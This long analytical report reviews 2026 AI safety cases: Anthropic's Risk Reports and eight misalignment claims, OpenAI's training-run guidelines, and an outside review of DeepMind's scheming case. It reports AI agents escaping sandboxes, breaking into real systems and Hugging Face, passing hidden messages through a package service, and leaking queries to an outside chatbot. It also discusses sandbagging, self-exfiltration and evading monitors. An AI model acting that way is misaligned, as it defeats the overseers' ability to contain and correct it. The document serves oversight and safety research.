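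A sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 followed in February 2026. METR (2026) reviewed the version of 11 February and then received a revised one on 3 March, so a citation of the sabotage report is ambiguous unless it gives the version.

Later in February, Anthropic adopted version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's safety framework, and published its first company-wide Risk Report, which covered several kinds of catastrophic risk rather than sabotage by one model. In April, it published *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model. The company rated the risk as very low but higher than for its earlier models, and expected that it would need to speed up its work on safeguards to keep risks low.

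The second company-wide report, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), came out on 14 August and runs to 186 pages.

### What a report has to cover, and when

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months under version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Each report describes the models and safeguards as they stood on a coverage date no more than 30 days before publication. The August report's coverage date was 15 July, the full 30 days before publication, so it doesn't cover Claude Opus 5, which came out after that date.

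A report must cover every publicly deployed model and any internal model that Anthropic has determined could pose significantly greater risks, from misalignment or automated research, than the models in earlier reports. At a minimum, this includes any internal model the company uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. If Anthropic determines between reports that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than any it has publicly analysed, it must publish a separate analysis within 30 days of that determination. The deadline doesn't depend on when staff first use the model, so a slow assessment delays publication.

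The August report covers two models that Anthropic hadn't released. Model 1 is broadly similar to Mythos Preview and its successor, Mythos 5. Model 2 is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, and Anthropic planned to keep it for internal use. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that Model 2 scored 62.8 percent on a measure of how well a model could replace Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3 percent for Mythos 5. On Anthropic's general capability index, Model 2 was only about 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5. Anthropic had not run its full set of pre-release tests on Model 2. Without the report, the public would probably not have known that the model existed.

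Risk Reports follow a schedule, so they can come after the decisions a safety case normally supports. Anthropic can release a model in September and first discuss it in a Risk Report the following February, although it must publish a separate analysis at release if the model is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. For internal deployments between reports, Anthropic explains afterwards whether its decisions still appear reasonable. This is a good way to learn from mistakes, but it comes too late to prevent a bad deployment, which depends on the company's separate review before internal use.

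### The eight claims about misalignment

The August report's misalignment section mainly concerns Mythos 5 and Model 2. Anthropic counts a computation inside a model as misaligned if it could plausibly influence the output and a reasonable person who fully understood the situation would object to it. The person might object that it is unethical, illegal or contrary to Anthropic's published principles for its models, but honest mistakes don't count as misaligned.

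Anthropic considers eight pathways to catastrophe. A model could hold back effort on safety research or actively undermine it. It could help later misaligned models by planting flaws in code or poisoning their training data. It could copy itself to outside computers, or keep running inside the company without permission. It could undermine research at other AI developers or decisions in major governments.

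The argument has eight claims, condensed here:

| Claim | What Anthropic argues |
|---|---|
| 1 | The models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities |
| 2 | Expected harm from the misalignment it knows about is low |
| 3 | Unknown, severe misalignment across many situations ("pervasive") is very unlikely |
| 4 | Expected harm from unknown, severe misalignment that appears only in particular contexts is low |
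| 5 | Its safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from the kinds in Claims 2 and 4 |
| 6 | Its safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent one from the kind in Claim 3 |
| 7 | Its threat modelling is sufficient |
| 8 | The risk from misalignment that someone engineers deliberately is low |

Claims 2 to 6 fit into a formula. Anthropic divides naturally occurring misalignment into three kinds: known, unknown and pervasive, and unknown and context-dependent. For each kind, the expected harm through the eight pathways is

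(chance that it occurs) × (harm if it occurs) × (share of the harm that safeguards don't prevent)

The total is the sum of the three results. Known misalignment certainly occurs, so Anthropic relies on the harm being small and the safeguards working. For pervasive misalignment, it relies mostly on the low chance that any exists, because it has only modest confidence in its safeguards against a problem its tests missed. Claims 7 and 8 cover other pathways and deliberate engineering, which the formula leaves out.

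#### Why so much depends on Claim 1

A covert capability is a model's ability to deliberately undermine the oversight Anthropic uses to judge and control it. Examples are planning without any sign of the plan in its written reasoning, and disguising a harmful action as a normal one. This is close to what Google DeepMind calls stealth. Anthropic's evidence comes largely from tests on which the models do badly, which raises the same doubt about whether they are sandbagging. The first limitation Anthropic lists is that covert capabilities may be stronger than they look.

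Much of the other evidence is that Anthropic has looked for severe misalignment and not found it. Claim 3, for instance, has four supporting arguments. Anthropic considers pervasive misalignment "unlikely" given either its experience with earlier models or its alignment tests, and "somewhat unlikely" given either its experiments in training models to misbehave or how it trained the models being assessed. It combines these four ratings into "very unlikely". That would be reasonable if the arguments were independent, but they mostly assume that Anthropic would see misalignment if it looked for it, so they would all be weaker if Claim 1 were false.

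Shared dependence can also make the multiplication understate the risk. Suppose, with invented figures, that Claim 1 has a 90 percent chance of being true. If it is true, there is a 1 percent chance that pervasive misalignment exists, and the safeguards would miss 20 percent of the harm. If it is false, those figures are 10 percent and 90 percent. Multiplying the average chance of misalignment (1.9 percent) by the average share missed (27 percent) gives about 0.5 percent of the possible harm. Working out the two cases separately and adding them gives about 1.1 percent, because misalignment is more likely in the case where the safeguards miss more. Anthropic accepts that many other claims would fail if Claim 1 did, but it rates them in words, so readers can't tell how much risk the shared dependence adds.

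#### Would the monitors notice?

Claim 5 makes a four-step argument about harm that starts inside the company and that Anthropic could still reverse. A misaligned model would have to make many attempts, many of those would happen where monitors are running, the monitors would catch at least one, and Anthropic would then stop the model. If monitors had an independent 10 percent chance of catching each attempt, they would have about a 96 percent chance of catching at least one of 30 attempts. But if all 30 went through an unmonitored channel, the monitors would catch none. Knowing where the monitors run therefore matters more than improving their accuracy by a few percentage points.

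Having repeated chances to catch a model offers much less protection when one successful attempt is enough. If a model copied itself to outside computers, Anthropic might not be able to get it back. The company argues that it would probably detect the copying and contain the damage, but thezvi finds this argument unconvincing.

Incidents from Anthropic's own tests are evidence against the monitoring step. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three cybersecurity tests, which the company reported on 30 July, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems because an outside partner's test environment was mistakenly connected to the internet. Anthropic found these incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published in September, adds a fourth incident,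 from January, found in transcripts that the first search had missed. Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe.

In all four cases, Anthropic was running the models without their usual cybersecurity safeguards and had told them they were in a simulation. The incidents are therefore weak evidence that a model would attack its own developer. They are stronger evidence about detection, because Anthropic took about seven months to discover that one of its models had broken into a real system. Claim 5 assumes that Anthropic would notice such things in time to act.

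#### Are eight pathways enough?

For Claim 7, Anthropic essentially argues that it thought carefully about how misalignment could cause a catastrophe and listed the pathways it found. A systematic method such as STPA, or an independent list from a second team, would strengthen the claim. The definition of misalignment also narrows the search. As thezvi points out, it excludes sloppy code and focuses on deliberate harm, while the summer's incidents at OpenAI mostly did damage as a side effect of models pursuing other goals. A company-wide safety case would need another section for such incidents.

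### The ratings and what changed

Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" in February to "low" in August. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* quotes the company's explanation, which cites the recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. Anthropic believed its arguments "likely still support" "very low", but chose the higher rating because it had become less certain. The decision was controversial inside the company.

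Raising the rating was sensible, but the new rating no longer follows from the eight claims. A better report would show which claim the incidents weakened and by how much. The February rating was also hard to reconcile with the argument, because the total risk can't be very low if the risk from deliberate engineering alone is low, as Claim 8 holds. thezvi also makes this point.

The policy requires Anthropic to assess the risk that remains after its safeguards, but doesn't define "low" or "very low". Readers can tell that the company is more worried than it was in February, but they can't tell whether they would accept the level of risk it calls "low".

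Anthropic kept its rating for automated research at "low". According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic was less confident in this rating because its models had reached the top of its best tests, which can no longer measure further improvement.

Anthropic had changed the threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons. The old one covered AI that could "significantly help" dangerous groups, and the new one covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. Anthropic reported that its models may give such groups significant help but don't meet the new threshold. The new wording may describe the danger better, but "below the threshold" doesn't mean the same thing in the February and August reports.

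### How the report compares with the four records

The misalignment section has no system model among its 23 parts, but a long appendix supplies much of the material for one. It describes the automated monitors that review transcripts afterwards, the security around the models' weights (the learned numbers that make up a model), the isolated test environments, the review of code changes, and the classifiers that block some actions in internal use. It also lists important limitations of the monitoring. The appendix contains far more about oversight than Google DeepMind published. The most useful addition would be a single table listing every route by which anyone can reach a model and the safeguards on each.

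The eight numbered pathways serve as a short hazard log. Anthropic assesses each one separately, and a reader can trace some to particular claims. For example, the two pathways about escape relate to Claim 5. Elsewhere in the report, Anthropic discloses several lapses that belong in a hazard log as near-misses. It trained a model directly on misaligned behaviour, and left some agents with access to sensitive resources unmonitored and unrestricted. It also exposed models' written reasoning to the process that grades them, which could teach a model to keep incriminating thoughts out of that reasoning. This last lapse bears directly on Claim 1, so Anthropic should link the two and reassess the claim whenever the lapse recurs.

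Anthropic partly matches its evidence to criticality. The policy allows the case against sabotage to be "relatively simple" while the risk is only plausible. It calls for "very high evidentiary standards" once AI does much of the research behind the risk assessment, since a misaligned model could then tamper with the evidence. Claim 5 also distinguishes internal from external use and reversible from irreversible harm, distinctions that roughly correspond to exposure and controllability. But the required evidence still depends mainly on how capable the model is. The policy doesn't specify how much stronger the evidence must be for an irreversible pathway than for a reversible one.

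The coverage date shows which models and safeguards a report describes, and the six-month maximum between reports works somewhat like an expiry date. The validity conditions that apply between reports are weaker. If Anthropic changes a safeguard after publishing, it may just track the change and normally disclose it in the next report, so a customer reading the August report in December can't be sure that all the monitors it describes are still running.

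Anthropic states its limitations candidly but sets no measurable thresholds for them. Besides stronger covert capabilities, it mentions that dangerous abilities or tendencies might change suddenly as models grow, that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, and that context-dependent misalignment may be more harmful and harder to find than expected. The pilot's table, which included numerical warning signs, was a better guide to when to reopen the argument.

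### Eleven months without the biological filters

Anthropic uses blocking classifiers, separate AI filters that stop a model from helping anyone make a biological weapon. It first released models with these classifiers in May 2025, but until April 2026 the classifiers didn't run on any traffic through the platforms where contractors talk to Claude and rate its answers for training.

The Next Web reports from the August document that about 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. Most of these people could hold open-ended conversations. Outside vendors had vetted them, but many of those vendors had no screening that could stop even the less skilled attackers Anthropic worries about. Anthropic thinks such an attacker could probably have got a job at one of the vendors before April 2026, for example as a red-teamer, someone who deliberately tries to get harmful answers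 out of a model.

The cause was a setting meant only for internal use. It turned off both blocking and logging, so nobody received a record of the conversations the filters would have flagged.

After discovering the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 search everything people had typed during those months. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and another 378 came from red-teaming exercises. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random sample of 30 red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations covered material with both harmless and harmful uses. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short.

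That conclusion is plausible, but staff read only 30 of the 378 red-teaming transcripts. Those transcripts were the best place to hide if an attacker could have got in by taking a red-teaming job. Finding nothing in a random 30 is compatible, at the 95 percent confidence level, with up to about 35 concerning transcripts among the 378. Reading the remaining 348 would be a small job for a company of Anthropic's size.

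The Next Web describes a second failure on the same platforms. In April 2026, after an outside tip, Anthropic confirmed that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to get an API key, a credential that gives software access to a model. They used it to run models outside their assigned work. Those models included Mythos Preview, which was accessible this way for about two weeks without the blocking filters. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it and found that nobody had taken model weights or customer data.

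#### An assumption nobody was checking

Anthropic published its February report while the filters were off. It now admits that it had not considered the contractor platforms as a source of risk, and has changed its February rating for this danger from "very low" to "low". The original rating depended on the filters covering everyone who could talk to the models without special permission. If Anthropic had stated this as a claim, it would have needed evidence to support it, and a list of account types would probably have been enough to reveal the gap. No outside reviewer could have found the gap from the published report.

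The classifiers may have been excellent. Tests of how well a classifier resists trickery don't show whether it is switched on, so a safety case needs separate evidence for each. Anthropic could have sent a request from every type of account each day that the classifiers should block, and raised an alarm if the model answered.

Counting the flags would also have revealed the problem. The later search flagged about 25 transcripts a week. The classifiers might have flagged a different number, but it should not have been zero for eleven months while red-teamers were deliberately asking for dangerous material. An indicator with only an upper limit would have missed this, so a safety case should include a lower limit too.

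Blocking and logging also depended on the same switch, so a hazard log that treated them as independent controls would have made the remaining risk look very small.

Anthropic infers that it is now more likely to have other problems of this kind that it doesn't know about. The same inference applies to the misalignment section, where Claim 5 depends on monitors running where the company thinks they are. Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing the gap, particularly since it meant correcting a published rating. Other developers can now look for similar settings in their own systems.

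### Redactions, staff and the trust

The policy allows Anthropic to redact a report mainly to meet legal duties or to protect intellectual property, public safety or personal privacy. The company must disclose that each redaction exists and aims to give a brief reason, which may be very general. At least 200 employees must receive the final report without redactions, and all staff with regular clearance get a version with few redactions. Staff can report possible breaches of the policy anonymously, and Anthropic promises not to retaliate. This is a real check because they can compare the public text with what they know, but they work for the company and many own shares in it.

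In August, Anthropic also had Mythos 5 check the draft of the misalignment section. The model had access to internal messages, documents and code, and took 24 minutes. Its review called the section candid overall but described one part as "more reassuring than the full record supports". It also noted that a mechanism for keeping certain material out of training had failed repeatedly. It criticized Anthropic for completely redacting an incident that the model considered among the most informative about alignment, and said a less detailed account could have been public. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published them. They are useful leads for human reviewers, but a model's opinion on whether models like it are safe can't count as independent evidence.

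The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, approve each report and then share it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to hold Anthropic to its public mission. Anthropic needs their explicit approval only if its decision to go ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose similar risks anyway.

The trust can also require a public or private outside review of all or part of a report, but it had not done so for the August report. METR reviewed two sections anyway. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose that Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their review but removed nothing.

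Otherwise, a full outside review is required only when a report covers a "highly capable" model and has significant redactions, meaning ones that prevent readers of the public version from meaningfully judging its conclusions. Anthropic's leaders, the board or the trust decide whether the redactions are significant. A model counts as highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the threshold for automating AI research.

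### The threshold Anthropic says it has met

One way to meet that threshold is for AI progress to reach double its usual pace, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research. Gains compound, so doubling the pace squares the yearly gain. In the policy's example, a normal year multiplies models' effective computing power by 9, and a year at double the pace multiplies it by 81.

In August, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than double. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk was low but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold by 15 July. On 10 November, Anthropic disclosed in a stock-market filing that it had met the threshold (Zinner, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, 2026). It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models,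 not on observations of current ones. A day earlier, it had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain about this.

The policy allows decisions based on expectations, and waiting for proof could mean acting too late. But Zinner found no announcement on Anthropic's policy page, where the August report was still the latest entry on 12 November. Investors learned of a major change to the company's risk assessment from a share prospectus before it appeared in any Risk Report. The prospectus doesn't identify the future models or give the forecasts behind the decision.

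The next Risk Report is due by mid-February 2027. If it has significant redactions and covers a highly capable model, Anthropic must get a full outside review. A determination about future models doesn't clearly make any current model count as highly capable, so Anthropic could argue that the rule doesn't apply yet. The trust could settle this by asking for a review.

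## What OpenAI and other developers have published

Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both published arguments about models they had already trained. In September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines for deciding whether a training run should go ahead. Its own agents had escaped from a test two months earlier, and much of the guidelines' content stems from that escape.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

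In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills in an environment that should have had no internet access. The agents got round the controls and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release. The agents were also not supposed to be able to contact each other, but they left messages in an internal service that supplied software packages, and they reached the internet through the same service. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #79* that members of Congress demanded urgent action to find out what had happened.

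The incident showed that isolation alone is not enough to contain a capable model. A safety case for that test might have counted the barrier between agents and the barrier to the internet as two safeguards, even though one shared service could defeat both. Monitoring was a weak backup. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and frontier training runs, which it considered the riskiest work, and had not monitored every run in which a model used tools.

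OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. On 18 August OpenAI was still holding back its largest planned run. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, also reports that the company shifted resources towards safety. It extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and testing with tools for models at least as capable as its Sol model. Simple detectors read a model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring takes about 20 percent as much computing power as the activity it covers.

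### Safety cases for training runs

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* appeared on 28 September 2026. It proposes requiring developers to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a full safety case, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" because each new level of capability brings complexity that makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI is probably right, but this means a document written under the guidelines may fall well short of a safety case, so developers should state which parts are missing.

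*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* (卜) sets out what the documentation must cover. One part concerns alignment training, which aims to make the model behave as its developers intend. The team has to review the training data by hand and automatically, and tune the graders that score the model. Agents search for and repair faulty tasks that reward cheating. The team also has to track whether the model recognises when it is being tested and adjusts its behaviour, which would weaken most of the other evidence.

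To contain the model, the team must secure the sandbox (the isolated environment in which the model works) and the infrastructure that runs it, and keep attacking both to find weaknesses. It must also store transcripts of training, testing and internal use in a form nobody can alter, so that investigators can reconstruct what happened.

For monitoring, the team needs a system that misses as little known misbehaviour as possible, and a deadline for responding to high-priority alerts. If nobody acknowledges an alert in time, the run pauses automatically. The weak point is that the requirement covers only known misbehaviour. A list written in June 2026 might well have omitted agents leaving each other messages in a software service. Monitoring therefore depends on the same search for hazards that a hazard log would record.

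#### Dissent and vetoes

Once the training team has written its case, another team member writes a dissent report. The dissenter looks for flaws in the argument and independently estimates the risk, and the training team has to respond. Making one person responsible for finding defeaters is better than inviting comments and hoping that someone objects. However, the dissenter works for the company and may work closely with the people whose training run the report could delay.

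The case then goes to the head of safety, the chief scientist, and either the head of the research department or a vice-president, each of whom can veto the run. This gives safety staff more power than they have under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's main safety policy. There, a Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, and the company's leadership can reject its recommendations.

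The leaders all read the same document, written by one team, so they could all miss the same flaw. The dissent report should reduce this risk by giving them a second account of the run.

凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026) adds that the leaders in charge of a run should be accountable for its safety case and for the response to any incident, including in their performance reviews. This gives them a reason to take the case seriously but also to play down incidents, which makes the unalterable transcripts more important.

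#### When a new finding undermines the case

If the company discovers something that may invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, it must immediately start its plan for pausing every affected run. In the terms used for validity conditions, this is a re-evaluation trigger, and it is stricter than most of those in Anthropic's pilot report, which call for an investigation but don't stop the model in the meantime. How strict it is in practice will depend on who decides whether a finding is serious enough to start the plan.

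A misaligned model may have written training data for other models or graded their answers before its run was paused, and pausing doesn't undo this. The guidelines therefore call for a training process in which staff can easily trace every such use and remove its effects. A developer could also use the records kept for tracing to find out which other safety cases the problem affects.

#### What becomes public

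After a serious misalignment incident, researchers look for the cause by changing parts of the training or rerunning the model from chosen points. Employees get regular updates and can request the original transcripts and samples from the misaligned model. When the investigation ends, the company publishes its findings, a review of what went wrong and the changes it has made. It tells affected outsiders as soon as possible.

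The safety case has a smaller audience. According to the account, internal oversight bodies, such as the board's Safety and Security Committee, should be able to read it, and auditors should have enough access to check its claims. There is no mention of a public version, so under these rules the public learns most about the runs that went wrong. OpenAI says the guidelines are already going into practice, so a safety case for a training run may exist without any outsider knowing its contents.

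OpenAI could publish a case after the run has finished, when many of the details about that environment are no longer sensitive. The dissent report would be worth publishing with it, so that readers could compare two estimates of the same risk and see which objections the training team had answered.

### A leak during training

An incident on 20 September, eight days before OpenAI published the guidelines, shows how such rules might work. 日本時事新聞 reports that an agent being trained to search for information found a gap in the network settings and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitors noticed within 15 minutes, and someone began checking three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the work two and a half hours after that.

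In this incident, containment failed and monitoring worked, but the response was slow. Since August, OpenAI had expected its teams to pause an activity unless they could confirm within 30 minutes that an alert about a critical security boundary was false. If this alert concerned such a boundary, they missed the deadline by about two hours.

The automatic pause in the guidelines might not have helped, because it applies when nobody acknowledges an alert, and in this case someone responded almost at once. A run can therefore continue for hours while people investigate. An automatic pause if the alert isn't resolved by a second deadline would close this gap.

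OpenAI has also built a central system, Control Room, that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The company is trying to remove the delay, which comes from stored permissions, but this would make little difference when people take two and a half hours to give the order. It is more useful that frontier models also stop if Control Room goes down. At Anthropic, by contrast, one wrong setting turned off both the biological filters and the logs, and the models kept answering.

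After the leak, OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models until 1 October and added blocks in two independent layers. It published the guidelines during that pause.

### What OpenAI supplies of the four records

OpenAI's system cards provide test evidence, and outsiders also test its most capable models before release. Its general documents are closer than its system cards to the four records that should accompany a safety argument: a system model, a hazard log, a criticality analysis and validity conditions.

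#### System model

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, contains the beginnings of a system model. It divides a model's life into three stages, with a safety review of the model and its safeguards before the model moves to the next stage.

| Stage | Where people use the model | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Isolated environments for training and testing | Isolation and monitoring |
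| Internal deployment | Staff's ordinary work, outside the isolated environments | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring |
| External deployment | Work and personal use by the public and organisations | Alignment, classifiers and later investigation of misuse |

The move from research to internal deployment needs the most careful argument. OpenAI accepts that developers can't yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm during research. But once staff start using the model in their work, it can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal infrastructure, so preventing harm depends less on isolation and more on alignment.

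OpenAI's main justification for this change is a set of tests the model must pass first. Some check for particular failures, such as getting round security restrictions. Others replay recorded sessions from Codex, the company's coding agent, to see how the new model would behave. Replays are probably harder for a model to recognise as tests than invented scenarios, but a model that did recognise them could behave well until it left the sandbox. OpenAI also tests how easy the model is to monitor. A model is easier to catch cheating if it writes down its intention while reasoning.

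After the move, OpenAI continues to monitor all use of frontier models, especially for attempts to take data out of the company. Codex users normally have to run a tool that flags risky actions and sends them back for a decision. These safeguards would matter most if the tests were wrong, so a safety case should report how often they catch misbehaviour that staff have planted. It should also report how often OpenAI's red team escapes the research environment. The company has groups of its strongest models continually try to escape.

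The three stages describe OpenAI's practice in general and not any one deployment.

#### Hazard log

In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI names four categories of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It counts harm as severe if a single incident causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. It estimates the likelihood and severity of harm for each category except manipulation, where its methods are at an early stage. The four categories are too broad to be entries in a hazard log.

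OpenAI publishes more about near-misses. Last Week in AI (2026) reported at the end of September that the company had disclosed nine misalignment incidents. Any employee can propose an incident for publication, and the Safety Advisory Group settles disagreements. OpenAI also looks for incidents itself. These reports are good material for a hazard log. The report on the September leak, for example, includes the cause, the detection and response times, and a new control.

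A count of incidents is weak evidence of how often they happen. Nine incidents in a thousand runs would be much more worrying than nine in a million, and a company that monitors more will also find more. To let readers judge a trend, OpenAI would have to publish the amount of activity it monitored alongside the number of incidents.

#### Criticality

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* rates models by capability. A model rated "High" needs safeguards before release, and one rated "Critical" also needs them during development. *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) rates OpenAI's Astra model Critical for cybersecurity, the first time the company had given any model that rating. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without human guidance.

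On 7 August, before the rating was final, OpenAI decided that Astra might be at the Critical level. It then started monitoring all use of the model with tools and required its strictest security for that work. OpenAI therefore requires stronger safeguards when more could go wrong, but Astra's capability rating is the same whether the model is in a sealed test environment or has access to the company's infrastructure.

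OpenAI's reasons for controlling research so tightly would fit into a criticality analysis. Models in training haven't finished their safety training, and they take huge numbers of actions that nobody checks individually. Research can also involve much larger set-ups than public use does, and OpenAI gives the example of the 10,000 agents it ran on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics. OpenAI could use these facts about exposure and controllability to rate each deployment.

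#### Validity conditions

The *Frontier Governance Framework* commits OpenAI to documenting validity conditions, as the EU code requires, but OpenAI could do this without publishing them. OpenAI (2026) said the framework explains how its practices meet new legal requirements, and that the *Preparedness Framework* remains the foundation.

Two details in the framework would be useful in a public safety case. OpenAI treats the result of a single round of capability testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, and anyone making an inability argument should do the same. OpenAI has also treated models as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule out that they had.

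OpenAI also has a scale for loss of control. At its second tier, a model can reliably evade many kinds of detection, including monitors that read its reasoning, and can hide software flaws that survive expert review. At the third, monitoring can't reliably detect or rule out evasion of human control. OpenAI describes these tiers as exploratory, except for the parts about AI improving itself. They would still make good validity conditions. OpenAI relies on monitoring at every stage before release, so any safety case that depends on monitoring should lapse when a model reaches the second tier.

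### Twelve safety frameworks compared

Most published material from other developers consists of safety frameworks. An early version of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared three such policies. There were twelve policies by December 2025, when Stelling and colleagues published their scores.

The researchers made 780 judgements, one for each company on each criterion. For each one, they gave quotations from the framework, their reasoning and a suggestion for improvement. Overall scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic. The criteria fall into four groups. In the table, "best combined" is the score of an imaginary company that matched the highest scorer on every criterion in the group.

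| Group | Median | Best combined |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

Most companies scored close to zero on commitments to look for unrecognised risks, because their frameworks concentrate on fixed categories such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. A hazard log built from such a framework would probably omit risks outside those categories.

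Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. This limits any safety case that takes its objective from the framework, since a reader can't check whether a model meets an undefined standard. Measures against loss of control were also weak, and companies often described research they hoped to do.

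The gap between typical and best practice is largest in governance, which suggests that companies could improve their governance quickly by copying each other. In all three policies in METR's early comparison, the companies said they intended to explore accountability mechanisms, such as oversight by boards or third parties. In the later study, seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. Only Anthropic described in detail an executive responsible for risk, and it scored 75 percent on that measure. Microsoft, G42 and Cohere scored 25 percent for mentioning a similar role, and the median was zero.

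The scores are based on what companies had written, which may differ from what they do, and they measure the presence of commitments more than their quality. The benchmark comes from an earlier paper led by Campos, a co-author of the study, and another group might have weighted the criteria differently. Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI have published new frameworks or versions since the study.

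More importantly, a company with a poor framework could still publish a good safety case for a particular model, so the scores don't show whether Meta, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon or any Chinese developer has published a structured argument, a hazard log or validity conditions. Under the EU code, Microsoft and xAI have to document validity conditions for any model that the code's safety chapter covers, but the public gets at most a summary.

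### Three developers against the four records

The table below compares only Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI. "Partly published" means readers can see some of a record's contents but would need more to use it in reviewing a safety case. A capability level alone doesn't count as a criticality analysis. The table also has a column for the safety case's argument, because OpenAI's public documents contain parts of the records but no argument that those parts support.

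| Developer | Structured argument | System model | Hazard log | Criticality analysis | Validity conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Published: the 2025 scheming case | Not found | Partly published: three routes to harm, in prose | Not found | Partly published: immediate successors within four months |
| Anthropic | Published: the pilot and later risk reports | Partly published: a long appendix on safeguards | Partly published: eight pathways and several lapses | Partly published: separates reversible from irreversible harm | Partly published: measurable triggers in the pilot, coverage dates since |
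| OpenAI | Not found | Partly published: three stages and their safeguards | Partly published: four kinds of risk and incident reports | Not found | Not found: the company commits to documenting them |

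## Reviewing a published case

Anyone can review a published safety case, but a reviewer who has only the published text can't see what the developer left out. A reviewer with access to the company can ask for the missing records, though the company can usually remove confidential details from the review. Frontier AI now has examples of both kinds of review.

### The steps of an outside review

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* gives the results of one review and instructions for doing others. The steps run roughly in this order:

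1. **Prepare.** The team agrees on what a safety case should contain. New reviewers practise on a small case that another team has already reviewed.
2. **Read independently.** Each person reads the whole case alone and writes down every doubt before any discussion.
3. **Check the scope and the logic.** The team establishes which decision the case supports and what it covers, then tests whether each claim follows from the ones below it. Two of the reviewers took one branch of Google DeepMind's argument each, then criticised each other's work.
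4. **Model the system and its risks.** The reviewers draw their own system model, work out their own risk pathways and rate the criticality.
5. **List the defeaters.** Each doubt gets a label that ties it to the claim it threatens and, where possible, a suggested fix.
6. **Weigh the evidence.** For each claim, the team asks whether the results would be likelier if the claim were true than if it were false.
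7. **Write counter-cases.** A counter-case is a structured argument that the safety case doesn't justify its conclusion. It doesn't have to show that harm will occur.

Reviewers should work out their own pathways to harm before they read the developer's, because people who have seen a list of hazards tend to think of the same ones. Barrett and colleagues couldn't fully do this, since Google DeepMind describes its three sabotage routes in the same paper as its argument, and the whole team had read them before brainstorming. A developer can help by keeping its hazard log in a separate file, which reviewers open last.

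Even so, the team found routes to harm that the paper doesn't discuss, and worked out four of them in detail. Three don't require stealth from the model, and in the fourth the software around the model could provide some of the stealth. In one scenario, published in April 2026, a researcher tests an agent in a sandbox with unrestricted internet access. In July, Anthropic disclosed that a similar mistake had let its models break into real systems during three cybersecurity tests.

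### What the review cost

Six people spent about one day a week for three months on the review, or roughly four person-months in total. That covered a single round, in which the team wrote its review and Google DeepMind had a chance to comment on a draft. Some of the reviewers had never worked on a safety case, so an experienced team would probably be quicker.

Barrett and colleagues spent part of the time, though they don't say how much, rebuilding what Google DeepMind hadn't published, including a definition of severe harm, a system model, risk pathways and a criticality rating. Publishing these records wouldn't have saved all of that time, because Barrett and colleagues want reviewers to produce their own versions anyway. But they could have compared their versions with the developer's and asked about the differences. They add that with closer contact with the developer, they might have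 rejected the case early and asked for the missing records before continuing.

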